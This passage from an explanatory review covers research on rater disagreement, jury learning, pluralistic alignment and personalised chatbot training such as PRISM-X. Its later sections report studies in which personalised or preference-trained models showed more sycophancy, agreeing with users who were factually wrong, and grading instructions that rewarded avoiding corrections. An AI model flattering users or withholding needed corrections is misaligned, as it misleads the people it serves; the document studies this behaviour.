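Knowing a person's group does not improve accuracy, because "not toxic" is the better guess in both groups. It reduces the loss by only 0.005 nats, close to the figure for demographics in the Kumar ratings. Also knowing how strict the person is, which can be seen from their past labels, makes this reduction about ten times as large. The groups do differ, but much less than people within each group do.

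*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports that Pei and Jurgens found ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied systematically with age, gender, race and education. Both later worked on *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which used the same ratings to train a model. But the four traits hardly improved the model's predictions for new people.

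*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measures the strength of such links in about 3,000 labellings of social media posts about US elections, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The strongest link, with a V of 0.27, was between raters' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variation that a trait accounts for, so ideology accounted for about 7%. Where raters lived had a V of roughly 0.08 to 0.15, which was also statistically significant but accounted for at most about 2% of the variation.

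### Known and unknown raters

Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict individual raters' labels on five tasks, including the safety ratings in DICES-350, with 2,614 raters in all. When the test raters also appeared in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more, and combining the traits with the ID number made no substantial difference beyond that. For raters who were not in the training data, neither the traits nor the ID number helped.

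The researchers suspected that the model was using combinations of traits to identify individuals. If a dataset has only one Asian man in his sixties with a college degree, those four facts identify him as well as a rater ID would. They compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who shared a common one. Including the traits improved predictions mainly for the unique raters, and brought no consistent gain for the others. A developer who tests a model only on raters it saw in training could easily mistake its ability to identify individuals for knowledge about demographic groups.

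The study used only traits that all five datasets record, so it left out religion and politics, the most useful traits in Sorensen and colleagues' tests. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found that demographics improved predictions, while rater identifiers made them worse than using the text alone.

In demographic prompting, a developer tells an existing model to answer as a person with certain traits, without training it further. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the model five of the rater's own past labels, chosen because their texts were similar to the new one. The table gives F1 scores for two open models (higher is better). The two datasets' scores use different versions of F1, so they can't be compared with each other.

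| Information in the prompt | Hate speech, Llama 3.1 | Hate speech, Mixtral | DICES-350, Llama 3.1 | DICES-350, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.593 | 0.648 | 0.290 | 0.232 |
| Demographic role | 0.515 | 0.644 | 0.298 | 0.256 |
| Five past labels | 0.626 | 0.632 | 0.355 | 0.306 |

The hate speech columns come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Past labels did better than the demographic role in three of the four columns, and the role made Llama clearly worse at predicting hate speech labels. A prompt can change a model's answers without improving them. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that Beck and colleagues found that prompts listing all five traits they studied changed the most labels. It also cites Alipour and colleagues, who found that the difficulty of a text and the rater's sensitivity explained more variation than demographics did.

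Demographics helped more when Lo and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa. They made almost no difference for hate speech, but on DICES-350 they raised the score for new raters from 0.34 to 0.40. The gain shrank to about 0.01 when the training data included other people's labels for the same conversations. Orlikowski and colleagues allowed this kind of overlap, which may be one reason they found no benefit from demographics in DICES-350. If so, demographics could still help somewhat with conversations that nobody has labelled.

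A model can also try to predict how a whole panel will divide, without identifying anyone. *Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on hate speech, offensive language, abuse, sexism and irony in English, Arabic or Italian. Predictions were closer to the real division of labels when the prompt said that the task was subjective and asked the model to consider different perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants. Adding labelled examples helped less. For tweets about Brexit, examples reduced the smallest distance from the real division from 0.19 to 0.18. The paper reports results for the best combination of model and prompt on each dataset, so an untuned prompt would probably do worse.

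### What chat training does to the predictions

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chatbot, made models worse at simulating Pew's respondents and can also make them worse at predicting an individual's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In many of the tests, the model saw several answers from one person and had to predict the next.

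Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved people's preferences between chatbot replies, which are close to what tuned models train on. The same models mostly kept or improved their accuracy on ordinary tests with one correct answer, so tuning had not simply damaged their ability to learn from examples.

When predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned version of Gemma was right almost as often as the base version (40.4% of the time, compared with 42.1%), but its loss was much higher (4.10, compared with 1.50) because it was far too confident. On average, the probability it assigned to its best guess differed from its actual accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model.

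Spectrum Tuning is an alternative that trains a base model on series of answers from a single source, such as one person, and scores it only on the answers. Before it sees the first answer, the model does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. It can then narrow its predictions as more answers arrive. On new datasets, the tuned model had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, although accuracy improved in only 3 and fell in 2.

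Predicting individuals remained difficult. For personal answers in the Habermas Machine data, the best of the nine models, given at most two earlier answers, had a loss of 1.97. This is slightly worse than giving each of the seven options an equal probability, which has a loss of ln 7 ≈ 1.95.

*SimBench* tests predictions about groups instead of individuals. It combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and DICES, and scores a model by how much closer its prediction is to the real distribution of answers than an even split would be. If people divide 70 to 30 and a model predicts 60 to 40, it scores 50 because its error is half that of an even split. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, so current ones may well score higher. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

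Here too, instruction tuning made predictions worse when opinion was divided. It improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as opinion became more divided, and base models did better once a yes-or-no question split more evenly than about 76 to 24. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the tuned models gave percentages as output while the base models' predictions came from token probabilities. But the Spectrum Tuning results point the same way without that complication.

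The five models tested also scored worse when the prompt specified a group. Their scores fell most for groups defined by religiosity (9.9 points) and politics (5.0), and least for groups defined by gender (1.2). The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Religion and politics, where scores fell most, were also the traits Sorensen and colleagues found most informative about individual raters.

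## From differing labels to one model or one rule

Developers have to build systems that make a single decision even when raters disagree. A moderation filter must either hide the tweet about the "weirdo making memes" or leave it up, although the tweet's five raters split three to two. Chatbot developers face the same problem. In the DICES conversation about why Asian people are "so scrawny", 70 of the 104 raters saw nothing unsafe in the chatbot's noncommittal reply, while Google's experts saw bias.

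The table applies five ways of using labels to these two cases.

| Method | The tweet | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority vote | Toxic, by three votes to two | Safe |
| Predict the whole distribution of labels | About 60% would call it toxic | About 67% would see nothing unsafe |
| Choose a jury of raters | Depends on who gets a seat | Depends, for example, on how many seats go to Asian raters |
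| Adapt to each user | Some readers see it and others don't | Different users get different replies |
| Write a rule and train raters to apply it | Depends on whether the rule covers insults to individuals | Unsafe if the rule requires the chatbot to challenge stereotypes |

Predicting the distribution keeps the most information but doesn't settle what to do. A platform that expects 60% of people to find the tweet toxic still has to decide whether that is enough to act on, and the number doesn't show who objects.

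### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose judgement counts. The developer specifies who should fill the 12 seats on a jury, such as six women and six men, and a model predicts how jurors of that kind would rate a comment. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by including more women for comments about women.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on the Kumar ratings. It learns from the text of each comment, the groups each rater belongs to, and the rater's own labels. For a new comment, it predicts a rating from 0 to 4 for every rater in the dataset. The system then randomly draws raters who fit the jury's seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of their averages. If the median is above 1, the system labels the comment toxic. The five real ratings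 of the tweet average 1.8, so a jury of those five people would have found it toxic.

The system can also find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Suppose members of group A would rate the tweet 0.4 on average and members of group B 1.9. With six seats each, the jury's average is

(6 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.9) / 12 = 1.15

and the tweet is toxic. Moving one seat from B to A lowers the average to 1.03, and moving a second lowers it to 0.90, which reverses the verdict.

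A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 steps on average. Adding raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their own labels reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87), but the jury model nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.60).

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an invented platform. In the 16 usable answers, people who were not white made up a share of the jurors 2.9 times as large as their share of the original labels. For non-binary people, the share was 31.5 times as large. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the jury model's greater accuracy rather than the moderators' choices. Running the jury model with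 the dataset's original mix of raters would separate these two effects.

To fill a jury seat reserved for a Black woman, the model predicts how a particular rater from that group would react to the new comment. The rater doesn't read that comment and may have labelled only 20 others.

The developer must also decide how to combine the jurors' scores. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for this, called welfare functions:

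w = [(j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here j₁ to jₙ are the scores from *n* jurors. When α is 0, *w* is the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, *w* is the geometric mean instead. Suppose four jurors score the chatbot's actual reply 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all give 6 to a reply that challenges the stereotype.

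| Welfare function | Actual reply | Reply that challenges the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Least satisfied juror (α = ∞) | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Either reply can therefore rank first among the same four people, depending on how much weight the developer gives to the one who objects. The calculation also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which the developer could not establish from PRISM's slider scores.

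### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making AI systems serve people with differing values rather than one average person. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of it. Suppose somebody asks a model whether the reply about Asian people was acceptable.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. The model would explain that the reply doesn't endorse the stereotype but also leaves it unchallenged.
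- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a chosen view. If the user asks for a judgement under Google's policy, the model would call the reply unsafe.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. Asked many times, a model matched to the DICES raters would find nothing unsafe about 67% of the time.

Each form suits a different use. A person seeking advice may benefit from seeing several views. A model that matches the distribution of opinions in a population would give some users the majority opinion and others a minority opinion, and neither group would see the other opinion. Such a model is more useful for simulating a survey.

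The forms also have different weaknesses. Overton pluralism can create false balance if the developer counts a poorly supported view as reasonable. Steering towards a group can produce stereotypes of its members. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone has to choose which population the model should match.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary chat training reduces distributional pluralism. The training moved nearly all the models they compared further from people's survey answers. For Google's Gemma 7B and US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

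### Personalised training in PRISM-X

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the target. *PRISM-X* tested it on the people who had supplied the training data. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four versions of Meta's Llama:

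- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it for chat
- a pooled model, which the researchers trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences
- a personalised model, trained on the same preferences but with a separate code for each person
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant but no further training.

The pooled model learned by direct preference optimisation. For a preferred reply *y*₁ and a rejected reply *y*₂, the training reduces

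loss = −log σ(β[r(*y*₁) − r(*y*₂)])

where r(*y*) is the logarithm of the new model's probability of writing *y* divided by the original model's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For the personalised model, the researchers placed ten "soft tokens" before each message. These are lists of numbers that take the place of words and that training adjusts for each user. The total loss mixes two versions of the formula, one with the user's own tokens and one with generic tokens, so the model can also serve strangers.

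Each participant held four conversations, one of each of PRISM's three kinds and one about their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best of four unlabelled replies to their opening message, then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Finally, they ranked and rated the models and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
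|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people. Adapting to the individual added only 1.5 rating points. After the full conversations, participants did not rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the pooled one. The researchers suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people indirectly, through the subjects they raise.

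Reply length explains part of the pattern. First replies averaged 355 characters from the two trained models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, but the personalised model still led the generic one. The prompted versions also used small models and basic prompts, so their poor results are weak evidence about the memory features of leading chatbots.

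The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the replies for several traits on ten-point scales. The trained models scored higher on sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement (+0.50), on acting like a friend (+0.63) and on specificity (+0.46). Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. If these links are causal, the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points and the added specificity by about 2.2.

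They also cared how a model learns about them. Methods that rely on people's ratings or stated preferences scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### When simulated users replace people

Developers often test personalisation on simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. PRISM-X repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and their descriptions of their values and ideal AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in another it held its own conversations.

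| Who ranked the models | Agreed with the participant's favourite | Put the first-listed model top | Put the last-listed model top |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 69% | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32% | 45% | 7% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The 69% is how often participants' highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first, so even people's own judgements are not perfectly consistent. Both simulations came close to the overall order of the models, but ordering only four models is an easy test. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, reversing the result of the comparison the study was designed to make.

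Compared with real people, the simulated users also favoured subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, avoided abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and flattered the models far more. In conversations between real people and models, flattery from either side was followed by more from the other. When a simulated user flattered a model, however, the model became less sycophantic on its next turn, so a developer who relied on this simulation would have missed the escalation that occurred with real people.

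Jury learning also replaces people with predictions, but it trains on each rater's labels, whereas GPT-4o had only a description. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o, but these results are a good reason to check them against individuals as well as averages.

### What personalisation does to agreement

A personalised model may tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that called for correction or qualification. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to draw agreement, each from a fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile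 of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Because the users were fictional and the messages were designed to draw agreement, the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, and argues that a model can recognise someone's political views and still introduce other views.

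Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether human raters cause the problem. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right. Raters' preference for agreement therefore seems weaker than people usually assume when explaining sycophancy. It may also depend on who the raters are and what they are asked, although the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

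Evidence of harm to users is more limited. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had neither. Personalisation had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted, or whether they regretted sharing information. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time.

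The amount of personal information people disclosed rose faster with the version that had a memory. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice, but the memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions may have been responsible. The trial is good evidence against large effects within a week, but not against small ones or dependence that builds over months. It also did not test the concern in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) that personalised models could create an echo chamber around each user.

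### Does disagreement have to shape the system?

The main argument for pluralistic alignment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People legitimately differ about some questions.
2. Merging their labels hides minority views.
3. AI systems should therefore model the differences.

The first premise is true of only some disagreements. Part of the split over the tweet may come from inconsistency, since people often change their answers when asked the same question twice. A stable view is not necessarily legitimate either. A platform need not defer to somebody who always considers racial slurs harmless.

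The second premise is sound. The standard classifier's larger errors for Black raters show that the loss can affect some groups more than others. However, releasing individual labels is enough to make minority views visible again, whatever the finished system does.

The conclusion also requires the premise that minority views should affect the outcome. For example, a platform could predict that many readers would tolerate the tweet, but use that prediction only to send the tweet to a human moderator, who applies the usual rule. PRISM-X also weakens the practical case for modelling individuals, since training on pooled preferences produced most of the benefit.

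Some critics object that facts about what people think can't settle what a model should do. The chatbot's reply might be harmful even if 67% of raters see nothing wrong with it. Defenders can answer that a majority vote has the same problem and makes it harder to notice. Gordon and colleagues treat the choice of jurors as a moral decision that the developer is responsible for, and Sorensen and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whose values a model should follow. The point about majority votes is a good answer to anyone defending them, but it gives the developer no method for choosing the jury.

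Another objection is that a model should not serve some views. Sorensen and colleagues agree, and limit their definitions to reasonable answers and acceptable perspectives. But they count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, so a widespread prejudice can qualify. They therefore allow extra restrictions, such as safety rules. Somebody has to set these limits for everyone, so even a pluralistic system depends on a common rule.

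Platforms also need consistent decisions. A jury with fixed seats gives the same comment the same verdict each time, and personal filters change only what each reader sees. But a jury returns votes without reasons, so if it removes the tweet, the writer cannot look up which rule they broke or tell whether a milder insult would be allowed.

### The case for one written standard

A written rule can answer those questions. People can read it in advance and cite it in an appeal, and trained raters can agree far more when applying it than when giving their own opinions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar case for the company's public description of how its models should behave. Staff use the description as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and outsiders can criticise it.

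The public can help write such a standard. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process at Anthropic for collecting principles from a chosen population and training a model on them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used people's differing judgements to revise an existing rule. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

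The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its internal reviewers took into account risks such as mass political manipulation, which participants had no reason to consider when judging single replies.

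The 80% is a rough measure of public support for the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so minority views could still disappear. It did not ask participants whether they approved of the final wording.

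Sorensen and colleagues cite Twitter's Community Notes as a system that moderated misinformation by looking for consensus among users who often disagree. A large group that votes alike cannot meet that condition on its own, though it could win a majority vote.

The wording of a standard can cause problems, especially when an AI judge applies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to score well with an AI judge that used either these instructions or ones favouring the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original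 instructions for all 20 values. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions.
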